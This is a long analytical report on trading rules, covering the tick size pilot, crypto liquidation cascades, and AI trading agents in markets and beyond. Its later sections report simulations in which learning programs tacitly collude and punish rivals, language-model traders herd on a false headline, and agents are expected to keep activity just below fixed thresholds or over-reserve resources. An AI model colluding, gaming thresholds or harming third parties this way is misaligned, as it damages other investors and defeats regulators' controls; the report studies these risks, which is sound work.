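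The pilot's supporters had also hoped to make small companies' shares more attractive to investors. Pachare and Rainer (2018), in *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices?*, found no significant change in share prices when the exchanges announced the groups. Albuquerque and colleagues, cited by Rindi and Werner, associate the pilot with a fall in prices. Neither result suggests that investors expected a benefit. The pilot could not test whether a wider tick would persuade more companies to go public, because every company in it already had.

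### What the random draw settled

Average daily volume rose by 18% in Group 3 during the pilot and by 20% in the control group. Without the control group, supporters of the trade-at rule could have cited the rise in Group 3 as a success. Rosenblatt gives a rally in small companies' shares after the presidential election of November 2016 as the likely cause. Random assignment makes the groups comparable even on factors that nobody has thought of, which matching Italian shares with French and German ones cannot do.

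Random assignment does not isolate a rule's effect if the rule also affects the control group. Rindi and Werner found that quoted spreads in the control stocks widened by 1.77 cents in the first weeks, while similar stocks outside the pilot did not show the same change. They suspect a spillover. Market makers may have moved their attention to the test stocks, where they could earn more. If the whole increase was a spillover, the five-cent tick widened quoted spreads by about 3.2 cents, more than double the 1.45 cents estimated by comparison with the control group.

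But the outside stocks were not chosen at random, so the evidence for a spillover is weaker than that for the pilot's main result. The effect may also have been brief. In Rosenblatt's figures, which run for another year, the control group's quoted spreads barely changed relative to share prices.

The pilot was also too short to show how a wider tick would work in a crash. If crashes happen on one trading day in 1,000, as in the earlier example of a quoting duty, a two-year experiment has about a 60% chance of including none. Adding more stocks would not help much, because a market-wide crash hits them all on the same day.

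Firms may also respond differently to a temporary rule than to a permanent one. A broker is unlikely to hire analysts to cover small companies if the extra income will stop after two years. This is partly less of a problem for the results from the end of the pilot, because traders had by then had two years to adjust to the wider tick. But those results cannot show what firms would have built or whom they would have hired under a permanent rule.

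### A blocked experiment and the half-cent tick

The SEC planned another randomised experiment, the transaction fee pilot, to test lower exchange fees and a ban on rebates. The exchanges had designed the tick size pilot on the SEC's orders, but the largest of them sued to block this one. A federal appeals court struck it down in June 2020, ruling that the SEC had no authority to impose such a rule just to collect data. An experiment can therefore be harder to defend in court than a permanent rule, even though it affects fewer stocks for less time.

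In September 2024 the SEC cut the cap on these fees to a tenth of a cent per share without running the experiment. It also adopted a half-cent tick for stocks with an average quoted spread of 1.5 cents or less, which the listing exchange would check twice a year. According to Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized*, the SEC expected the smaller tick to apply to almost 1,800 stocks, which make up about 66% of shares traded. The SEC had proposed ticks as small as a tenth of a cent, but commenters found the plan too complicated and warned that the smallest tick might encourage undercutting, according to the law firm Katten (2024).

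The pilot indirectly supports the half-cent tick. It showed that a tick wider than the natural spread raises costs, and the current one-cent tick may be too wide in this sense for stocks that always trade with a one-cent spread. But the pilot widened the tick for small companies, while the new rule narrows it for some of the most heavily traded stocks. A smaller tick should shorten queues and make it less valuable to be first in them. It will probably also increase message traffic, since the pilot's wider tick reduced it.

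The half-cent tick has not yet taken effect. Cboe and others challenged the 2024 rules in court, and the SEC suspended the changes to ticks and fees in December 2024. The court upheld the rules on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the changes were due to begin. The SEC then postponed the changes to November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). On 11 June 2026, the day it proposed to rescind the trade-through rule, the SEC postponed the half-cent tick again, to the first business day of November 2027.

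The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) explains that firms were already changing their systems for other new rules and for trading 23 hours a day. Nasdaq, the NYSE, Cboe and groups representing trading firms had asked for a delay. Canada postponed its matching rules to the same date, according to the Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA and CIRO to delay implementation of final amendments* (2026).

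The SEC may change the rule before then. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported in October that the agency could propose wider changes to its trading rules in early 2027. Gayed (2026) says in an investment newsletter article, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, that these will include the tick size. Traders still quote nearly all US shares priced at $1 or more in one-cent steps.

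## Cryptocurrency exchanges without stock-market safeguards

Cryptocurrency exchanges allow a much rougher comparison than the tick size pilot, which compared shares that differed in a single rule. These exchanges use the same kind of order book as stock exchanges and attract similar market-making and arbitrage programs, but they never close and have few of the safeguards that stock exchanges share.

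### Few shared rules

Crypto markets have no systemwide pause when prices fall quickly, Molly White writes in her newsletter. US shares have a market-wide circuit breaker, but each crypto exchange decides whether to have one, according to *Gone in 60 seconds*, a commentary by the law firm Seward & Kissel.

| Safeguard | US shares and futures | Crypto exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Joint rules stop a share on every exchange | Each exchange sets its own, if any |
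| Reference price | For shares, processors combine trades from all exchanges | Each exchange calculates its own |
| Quoting duty | Exchange rules, under the SEC's supervision | Private agreements at most |
| Futures losses larger than the trader's deposit | A clearing house and its member firms pay | An insurance fund pays, then traders with profits |

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires trading platforms to keep trading orderly under severe stress. They must also be able to reject orders that are clearly mistaken or that exceed preset price and volume limits. But each platform chooses its own limits, and MiCA sets no common rule for halting trading or duty to quote prices. Crypto derivatives that count as financial instruments fall under MiFID II instead.

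In the US, the CFTC requires futures exchanges to have controls that can pause trading, including trading in CME's bitcoin futures. The limit up-limit down bands cover funds that hold bitcoin, because those funds trade as shares, but not bitcoin itself. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that brings together national authorities, published a crypto framework in 2023. According to BIS (2026), it consists of high-level recommendations.

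### What happens to a leveraged position

The most popular crypto derivative is the perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of a coin and has no expiry date. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, puts trading in these contracts on centralised exchanges at about $58.5 trillion in 2024, more than three times the volume in the coins themselves. Some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their deposit, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share index futures at CME.

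In an example adapted from Chitra's, a trader deposits $1,000 and buys perpetual futures on 100 coins at $100 each. The position is worth $10,000, ten times the deposit, so a 10% fall in the price would wipe out the deposit. The exchange therefore closes the position a little earlier, which is called liquidation. It starts selling at $91, when the trader has lost $900. If it sells at an average of $90.50, the trader loses $950, and the exchange may put the remaining $50 into an insurance fund.

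If the price drops too fast, the exchange may find buyers only at $88. The loss is then $1,200, and the insurance fund has to pay the missing $200 to the traders who bet on a fall.

When the fund cannot cover such losses, the exchange forcibly closes profitable positions, a practice called auto-deleveraging. For example, it could match the failed position with that of a trader who had bet on a fall, and close both at $90, the price at which the deposit ran out. If the market is at $88, the winning trader loses the position and $200 of profit. Most exchanges choose which winning traders' positions to close by multiplying each trader's profit by their leverage, a formula that the exchange BitMEX introduced by 2016. Chitra estimates that exchanges with well over 95% of the trading volume use it.

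A clearing house for ordinary futures also shares out losses, but only among its member firms, and staff and courts can resolve disputes later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that resolving disputes later is often impossible where customers keep control of their own coins, so the exchange has to restore its solvency immediately by an automatic rule.

The rule can hurt the traders who keep the order book full. A market maker may own 100 coins and hold futures that gain $100 for every dollar the coin falls, so its total risk is close to zero. In a crash, the futures show a large profit, so the exchange may force them to close. Cryptonewz (2026) describes how this happened to market makers in October 2025. Without the futures, the firm loses $100 for each further dollar the coin falls, so it has good reason to sell its coins and stop bidding.

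### How liquidations set off further liquidations

A liquidation is a sale, so it can push the price down to the level at which the exchange closes the next position. Stop-loss orders had a similar effect in May 2010, but traders had chosen to place those orders.

A simple model with invented figures shows when the process stops. Suppose buyers take *D* million dollars of coins for every 1% the price falls, and every 1% also forces *L* million dollars of liquidations. If somebody sells *S* million dollars of coins, the price falls by

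*S* / (*D* − *L*) percent,

provided *L* is smaller than *D*. The table uses a first sale of $200 million.

| Bids per 1% fall | Liquidations per 1% fall | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | 2% |
| $50 million | None | 4% |
| $100 million | $50 million | 4% |
| $60 million | $50 million | 20% |
| $50 million | $50 million | Continues until liquidations slow or buyers return |

If half the bids disappear, the price falls twice as far when traders have no leverage. When each 1% fall triggers $50 million of liquidations, losing the same share of bids turns a 4% fall into one with no natural stopping point. Thin order books and leverage are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone.

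### Ether on GDAX, 21 June 2017

On 21 June 2017, somebody sold several million dollars' worth of the cryptocurrency ether in a single market order on GDAX, an exchange owned by Coinbase. According to the exchange's statement in Finance Magnates' *Ethereum Flash Crash Causes ETH to Temporarily Trade as Low as $0.10* (2017), the order traded against bids from $317.81 down to $224.48. The drop set off about 800 stop-loss orders and liquidations, and ether briefly traded at 10 cents. GDAX found no sign of wrongdoing and said its trading system had worked as intended.

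The price soon recovered to above $300. GDAX stopped ether-dollar trading while it investigated, according to Cryptonewz (2017), and at first said only that it would honour every trade. Two days later it offered to restore the accounts of customers whose stop-loss orders had executed or whose positions had been liquidated in the crash, as Fortune (2017) reported. By contrast, US stock exchanges had cancelled the worst trades of May 2010.

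A price band would probably have prevented most of this. With a 10% band, the original order could not have traded below about $286, and the rest of it would have waited while new buyers arrived. The quick recovery suggests there were plenty of buyers.

### 10 October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, the US announced 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, and crypto prices collapsed. Bitcoin dropped from $122,000 to roughly $105,000 on some exchanges and nearly $101,000 on others, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin’s $55K Crash Was Historic* (2026). The same trading position could therefore survive on one exchange and fail on another.

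The usual figure for the liquidations is about $19.3 billion in 24 hours, from the data firm CoinGlass. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* counts only $9.89 billion in 14 hours, 70% of it in the 40 minutes after 20:50 UTC. Both figures measure the size of the positions, which is many times the deposits behind them when leverage is high. Outsiders cannot easily check either one, because the largest exchange, Binance, no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations, according to Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*

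Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) found that bitcoin order books on several exchanges looked empty for several minutes, with substantial bids showing up only when the count included orders as far as 4% or 10% from the market price. Cosmos, a smaller coin, fell from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent on Binance. Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), a repost of Binance's explanation, attributes such prices to old limit orders, some of them from 2019. These orders had much the same effect as the stub quotes of May 2010.

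The exchanges reported very different totals for forced closures. Hyperliquid, whose trading records are public, forcibly closed over $10 billion of positions, according to insights4vc's *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*. CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* gives about $2.4 billion for Binance. Some of this gap may come from differences in what each exchange discloses. The value of open perpetual futures across all exchanges fell from $217 billion to $123 billion by the next day, according to Cryptonewz (2025).

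Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of profitable positions in 12 minutes. Chitra, who works for the crypto risk firm Gauntlet, estimates that profitable traders gave up $45–52 million more than was needed to cover the losses. BitMEX (2026) reports that auto-deleveraging on several exchanges broke market makers' hedges and led them to cut the quantities they offered. BitMEX competes with those exchanges, but its account is consistent with how the hedges work.

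#### Binance's prices for collateral

Binance had a problem of its own. Customers could use other tokens as their deposit, including USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Binance valued it at the price on its own thinly traded market, where it fell below $0.66. Its issuer was still redeeming it for a dollar, according to Blockworks' *Attack on Binance?*

Suppose a trader deposits 1,000 USDe and holds $4,000 of bitcoin futures, and bitcoin falls 10%. The trader loses $400, which leaves $600 of the deposit if the exchange values each USDe at $1, but only $260 if it values each at $0.66. If the exchange requires at least $300, it closes the position because of its own price for USDe.

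If Binance's timings are right, its collateral prices worsened the later part of the crash but did not start it. That makes it unlikely that using an outside price would have prevented the crash, as Blockworks suggests it might have. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs* (2025) quotes Binance's records, which show that the market reached its low at about 21:20 and that the severe fall in USDe and two similar tokens began after 21:36. In January 2026, Binance added that about 75% of the liquidations had come before its prices went wrong, according to Cryptonewz (2026). Both claims come from Binance, which was itself under accusation.

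Binance also acknowledged that delays in moving money between accounts had kept some customers from adding to their deposits. It paid $283 million within days to customers whose positions failed because of the three tokens, and had paid over $328 million by January. Its offers to customers and businesses totaled about $600 million, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). It has since added redemption prices to its calculations and set a soft minimum price for USDe. AMBCrypto reports that Binance also improved its circuit breakers.

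### Did the missing safeguards cause the damage?

Stock-market rules as they stand would not have been in force when October's cascade of losses began at 4:50 p.m. in New York. The daily price bands and the market-wide circuit breaker for shares had already stopped for the day. Crypto would need rules designed for trading at all hours, which US stock exchanges are only now working on.

Later crashes also suggest that the lack of a common halt was not the main reason the October 2025 crash was so severe. On 3 December 2026, bitcoin fell by about 11% and exchanges liquidated at least $2 billion of positions, according to Financial Watch's *Crypto Liquidations Top $2 Billion in 24 Hours as Bitcoin Falls* (2026). Two weeks earlier, a fall to $55,000 led to $2.7 billion of liquidations. Bitcoin fell only a little further in October 2025 than in December 2026, but the liquidations were nearly ten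 times as large. There was no common halt on any of these days, so something else must explain most of the difference. The amount of borrowing and the much deeper falls in small coins are likely reasons, although Binance's repairs may also have reduced the later liquidations.

Even if crypto had the same trading halts as the stock market, its leverage would still set it apart. The trader in the earlier example would lose the whole deposit if the price fell 10%. If the same deposit backed a $2,000 position, the price would have to fall by half to wipe it out. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that many traders also used one shared deposit for all their positions. This saves money in calm markets, but a fall in the weakest coin can force the exchange to sell the others.

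Some of the damage can be linked to a particular missing rule. A price band would have prevented trades in Cosmos at a tenth of a cent and ether at 10 cents, and using an outside price for USDe would have spared the traders whose deposits were sound. Missing rules are a much weaker explanation for bitcoin's fall of around 14%, which followed real news and affected every exchange.

A warning system would probably not have helped either. Garcia Seuma studied seven bitcoin crashes from 2022 to 2025, looking for the slower recovery from small disturbances that some systems show before they change abruptly. The price showed this pattern before five of the crashes, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news, including October's. The balance between aggressive buying and selling became less variable before all six crashes with suitable data, but in two of them the change was no greater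 than in many ordinary periods. The study is a preprint by one researcher and covers only seven crashes, but it gives an exchange little reason to trust an early warning.

### Whether one exchange should halt alone

The case against a halt is that hundreds of exchanges trade the same coins, so halting trading on one does not stop the price from falling on the others. When CME halted sterling futures in 2016, the pound kept falling elsewhere. A halt can also leave the exchange with larger losses. Suppose the exchange in the first example halts at $91, before it has sold the trader's position, and the price elsewhere is $85 when it reopens. The loss is now $1,500 on a deposit of $1,000. The insurance fund has to cover the other $500, and if it can't, more profitable traders lose their positions.

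This is a good argument against a long halt by one exchange, but it doesn't distinguish forced sales from voluntary ones. An investor who wants to sell can go to another exchange, but only the exchange that holds a position can liquidate it. A short pause would therefore hold back forced sales while bids collected for an auction, and it would give traders time to add money if transfers were working. The exchange would be risking its insurance fund, since the pause saves money only if the price recovers or new buyers arrive.

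The argument is also weak against price bands. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation (2026)* cites evidence from Makarov and Schoar that prices on different crypto exchanges can differ for long periods. When a price collapses on only one exchange, as Cosmos's seems to have done, that exchange can stop bad trades on its own with a band around an average of outside prices.

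A halt shared by all exchanges would address the objection more fully. An opinion article on the website of MEXC, another exchange, proposes short pauses for sharp falls, longer ones for sustained selling and a worldwide stop for a market-wide crash. But no authority could impose a worldwide stop on every exchange, and an exchange that stayed open would attract the others' customers.

### A comparison that could settle it

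CME's regulated bitcoin futures provide only a weak test of whether halts calm trading, even though they track the same coin and CME can halt them. The October 2025 crash allowed no comparison, because CME's futures closed for the weekend at 21:00 UTC, about 20 minutes before the low. Even in a midweek crash, calmer trading at CME might come from other differences rather than the halt, since its traders borrow less and a clearing house guarantees their trades.

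An experiment within one exchange would be more informative. The exchange could randomly choose half of its smaller coins to have a price band and a short pause on liquidations, while keeping the same leverage and collateral rules for both halves. Researchers could then compare how far prices fell and recovered, how much the insurance fund paid and how many profitable positions the exchange had to close. They would also need to check whether selling moved to the other coins.

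A crypto trial would not run long before a crash, whereas the two-year tick size pilot had a good chance of ending without one. *Bitcoin's billion-dollar wipeouts becoming an increasingly familiar sight* (Haidar, 2026) reports that daily liquidations of bitcoin positions exceeded $500 million 13 times in the year to mid-November 2026. The trial would show whether bands and pauses help on one exchange, but not what a halt on all exchanges would do, because every coin in the trial would still trade elsewhere.

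## Learning and language-model traders under the present rules

Crypto exchanges have fewer rules than share and futures markets, but traders use familiar kinds of program on them. The rules in share and futures markets have stayed largely the same, while some of the programs have changed. Older programs follow instructions that a person wrote. Some newer ones use reinforcement learning, trying out actions and repeating those that earned the most. Others leave the decision to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which reads prices and news and replies with an order.

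Learning and language-model traders might weaken the present rules. Many firms may rely on the same few models and so trade alike, a strategy may change after its owner has tested it, and a program may learn where the thresholds are.

### Who uses them so far

Robinhood, a US broker for small investors, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Professional firms seem more cautious. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Seers (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms used AI agents, but that figure covers all uses, not just trading.

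Language-model traders are also slow. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, and found that one decision took more than four minutes. A speed bump of a few milliseconds makes no difference to a trader like that.

All this is field evidence of use, not of harm. The evidence on crashes and collusion comes from simulations.

### Many traders, few models

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that traders running the same model may make the same mistakes, so a market design that copes with random mistakes may fail when the mistakes are correlated.

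Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 originally used models from the GPT-4 family. They also cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula for how many independent forecasters *N* correlated ones are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If the study's figure follows this formula, *r* is about 0.68, and even a thousand such forecasters would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

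Traders who act alike do no harm when their shared judgement is right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with a market maker, traders who traded at random, and traders run by one family of language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). With all three, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as language-model traders replaced the random ones. But in the same study, Wang and Saxena report that traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together, and that more capable models acted more alike.

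Experiments with human traders are an uncertain guide to how language models behave in a bubble, when prices rise far above what an asset is worth. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) concludes that the models do not trade as people do. They can still produce bubbles, as they did on a simulated social network in a study that Wang and Saxena cite.

### A crash inside the price bands

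Wang and Saxena tested whether shared reactions could crash a market with price bands. They first asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what to do with a holding of 300 shares in 108 situations. Half the situations included an unsourced headline saying the company was under investigation over its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money.

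The researchers then put up to 800 agents with these habits into an artificial market for one stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, and other traders bought whenever the price was below $100. Without agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell at least 5% in 2% of runs, compared with 92% of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 300.

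A simplified version of LULD did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average price that sets the band fell along with the market.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The last column starts with a large sale like that of May 2010.

| Control | After the false headline | After the large sale |
|---|---|---|
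| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| LULD | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Freeze on the agents' new orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents stop trading once they have lost 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents ignore news without a second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |

After the large sale, which was faster, LULD paused trading about twice per run and prevented about half of the extra fall. The freeze worked better because the first sharp drop triggered it, it lasted ten minutes, and it needed no decision from the model. It also caused false alarms, stopping the DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times per calm hour and the Gemini agents 2.4 times.

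The loss limit worked only because it made agents stop trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with an order to sell at the same 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended in a fall of more than half. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, as stop-loss orders do in a cascade.

The number of agents needed might be larger in a real market than in the simulation. The 400 accounts are less than 0.3% of Robinhood's total, but the simulated share was so thinly traded that a sale of about $12 million moved its price by 2.6%. Every agent in a run also held that share and used the same model, while real accounts may hold many different shares and run different models.

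The simulation probably also overstates how well the freeze works, because the other traders in it never stop buying. On 6 May 2010, many of the firms whose systems shut down would normally have been buyers. If AI agents come to do much of the buying in a real market, freezing them could make a crash worse.

### Programs that change after a test

EU rules require a firm to retest a program when it changes substantially. A reinforcement-learning program can change its behaviour while its code stays the same, because it keeps learning from its trades. A language-model trader can change when its owner connects it to a newer model. Four of the seven open-source designs that Wang and Saxena examined now support newer models such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3.

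Replaying a past crisis may also be a poor test of a language model. In 2013, hackers posted a false news report from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Wang and Saxena showed the report to Gemini, which sold in 28% of cases when the text named Barack Obama and identified the hoax in most of its other replies. When they changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had apparently remembered the event instead of judging the claim. A trading model tested on famous crashes may therefore perform better than it would in a new one.

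A test of a learning program also has to include the right competitors, because the program learns from what they do. Two programs that each look harmless may learn something together that neither would have learned alone.

### Learning to collude without communicating

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated two trading programs that learned to stop competing with each other. In each round, both programs were given the value of a new asset. A market maker raised the price when they bought, so each program's purchases made the asset more expensive for the other.

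In an invented example, the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit the programs buy raises the price by $1.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| Only B holds back | 4 | 3 | $7 | $20 | $15 |

Both traders earn more by holding back than by competing, but each would earn still more by buying 4 units while the other bought 3. In a single round, rational traders would therefore compete.

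The programs use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a score *Q* for every order size *x* in every situation *s*, which consists of the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. After each round it updates one score:

new *Q*(*s*, *x*) = 0.99 × old *Q*(*s*, *x*) + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation).

At first the program mostly chooses orders at random, but over time it increasingly chooses the order with the highest score. The two programs never communicate, and neither has any information about who else is trading.

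Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each set of conditions and measured collusion as

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In a market with little random trading, Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. This is close to the most the programs could have gained. In the example, even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than two competing programs.

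In these quiet markets, the programs learned to punish each other for heavy trading, which the last price revealed. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for one round, both traded aggressively in the next round, which lowered both their profits, and then gradually returned to trading less. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the threat of punishment had sustained it.

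In markets with a lot of random trading, the price reveals too little for punishment to work, but the programs earned more than the competitive profit anyway because their learning was faulty. If a large order coincides with random trades in the same direction, the program loses heavily, gives that order a low score and seldom tries it again. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order, and later results bring the score back down. Large orders therefore end up with scores that are too low, and both programs trade cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade more, the other did not respond.

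Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper says there was none. The absence of an agreement matters for whether anybody broke the law, but it does not change the result for other investors. In the paper's simulations, prices reflected less information and the market became less liquid as collusion increased.

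Another reason for doubt is that the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. No firm could carry out that much trial and error in a live market, though Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated ones. Newer learning methods may be faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites work by Frick in which one such method reached above-competitive prices much sooner than Q-learning, but in a market for products, not securities. Collusion also generally weakened as Dou and colleagues raised the number of programs from two to nine.

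### Why a halt or a message limit would not notice

Collusion of this kind makes prices move less. In the example, the price rises by $6 instead of $8, so it stays further from any price band or trading halt. Each program sends one order per round, smaller than it would send under competition, so the order passes size caps and credit limits and does not raise the program's order-to-trade ratio. A label could identify the program, but not how much it would have bought if it had been competing.

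An authority could look for punishment by running the programs together and forcing one of them to trade more, as the researchers did. But this test would find nothing in a noisy market, where the programs do not punish. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory may prevent punishment but make the faulty learning worse. Antitrust law does not solve the problem either because, as they note, enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent.

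### Learning where the thresholds are

Human traders may sell early when they expect a halt, and a learning program could learn to do the same after losing money in several halts. The programs in the collusion study did learn a threshold that nobody had given them, ignoring small price disturbances and responding to larger ones.

A program would learn slowly from real halts, however. Under the update rule above, each new experience has a weight of 1%, so the program would need about 69 halts in the same situation to move a score halfway to its new level. Market-wide halts in the US are too rare to provide that many examples. Single-stock pauses are far more common, and a firm can simulate as many as it likes. A language model can read the rule, so it does not need the experience.

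This is still the least tested of the three concerns. Wang and Saxena measured how the models responded to prices and news without telling them about a price band, so their agents had no reason to sell early. A better test would be to tell half the agents about the band and compare how the two groups trade as the price approaches it.

### Are the existing controls enough?

One view is that the rules need no change, because existing controls apply to any order. A size cap works the same way whether the mistake came from a person, a fixed program or a language model. The crash simulation partly supports this view, because the freeze and the loss limit used only prices and positions, which a broker can already see.

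The same simulation also shows a weakness in the argument, because an agent that sells 300 shares it owns passes every ordinary check, yet the damage comes from hundreds of agents doing so within four minutes. None of the seven open-source designs that Wang and Saxena audited has a loss or position limit outside the model. These designs are research prototypes that do not send orders themselves, but anyone who connects one to a brokerage account would have to add such limits or rely on the broker's.

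The Bank of England is considering whether new rules are needed. It told Parliament in April 2026 that it was testing whether AI agents would herd and worsen sell-offs, and it rejected the charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June, Breeden questioned whether rules that apply regardless of technology would remain sufficient. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also suggested building public policy aims into the agents' objectives, a dispositional remedy.

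The Bank has more urgent concerns than AI trading, though. Breeden put cyberattacks first, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee broadly did the same in July. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports that the committee stressed cyber risks and the high share prices of AI companies.

Other authorities are also at an early stage. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI, according to Breeden. That month, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about herding and correlated trading by AI agents at registered brokers, Wang and Saxena report.

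To use a kill switch only on AI models, an exchange would have to recognise their orders within seconds. EU labels already identify the program behind each order, but the exchange would also need to know which model the program relies on, since a fault in one model could affect programs at many firms.

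## Which of these rules could work for AI agents outside finance

AI agents also shop, write software and negotiate for their owners, often in places where no regulator can order a halt or set a price band. The argument for giving them rules like those of the markets has four premises:

1. Agents that each serve their owner well can still produce a collective failure.
2. Giving each agent better aims would not be enough to prevent it.
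3. Rules of the shared venue contained such failures in financial markets.
4. The conditions that made those rules work also hold for AI agents.

### Agents that serve their owners but fail together

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program charged 0.9963 times its rival's price, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times its rival's price, possibly because the seller did not own the book and meant to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) explains that the two rules together multiplied the price by 0.9963 × 1.270589, or about 1.266, each day until the book cost $23,698,655.93.

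At that rate, the price of a $20 book passes $20 million after 59 days. If the programs had updated their prices ten times a second, the increase would have taken about six seconds.

These programs served their owners badly, since nobody pays $23 million for a biology book. That gave the owners good reason to fix them, and one of the sellers did switch its program off. Owners have much less reason to fix a program when the harm falls on other people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This helps the user but harms the restaurants and other diners. If every assistant does this, people will struggle to find a table even though the restaurants are half empty.

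Experiments also show agents failing together. Hammond and colleagues cite one in which 15 language models managed shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided using up the resource in only 54% of cases. The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes simulated learning programs that withdrew money from an investment fund in a way that hurt them all. These results show that such failures are possible, but not how common they will be among real agents.

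### Would better-disposed agents be enough?

A developer could train its assistant to reserve only one table, but the assistant would then find fewer free tables than rivals that reserve ten, and its user might switch to a rival. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) see the same problem with safety checks in *Distributional AGI Safety*, since checks can make an agent slower and more expensive to run. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but acknowledge that the costs and risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

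A considerate agent also needs to know what the others are doing. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, points out that nobody may be able to see the whole system, because the agents belong to many people and organisations. For example, an assistant can see that a restaurant is fully booked, but not that half the reservations are duplicates.

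There is still a good case for working on agents' dispositions. An agent that cares about other people may hold back in situations that no rule covers because nobody foresaw them. An agent without such concern may also learn to follow only the letter of a rule. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their bursts of transactions just below any fixed threshold.

Models that start with similar capabilities can also differ in their disposition to cooperate. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, groups of agents based on GPT-4 cooperated about 70% of the time at first and less in later generations, while groups based on Gemini often cooperated less than 60% of the time.

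If a few models run most agents, a developer can change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once. Each agent then loses less by showing restraint, because many of its competitors become more restrained too. This makes changing agents' dispositions more promising than it was for trading programs, which rival firms wrote separately. But the change affects only one developer's customers, and they can instruct their agents to be less considerate or switch to another model. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much where self-interested companies develop the agents independently.

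Tomašev and colleagues propose hidden triggers that change, to stop agents from gaming thresholds. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, because agents can't rush to act before a trigger they can't locate. However, honest owners could not plan for a hidden trigger, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the authority was using it fairly. US exchanges kept their simple price trigger partly because firms valued certainty.

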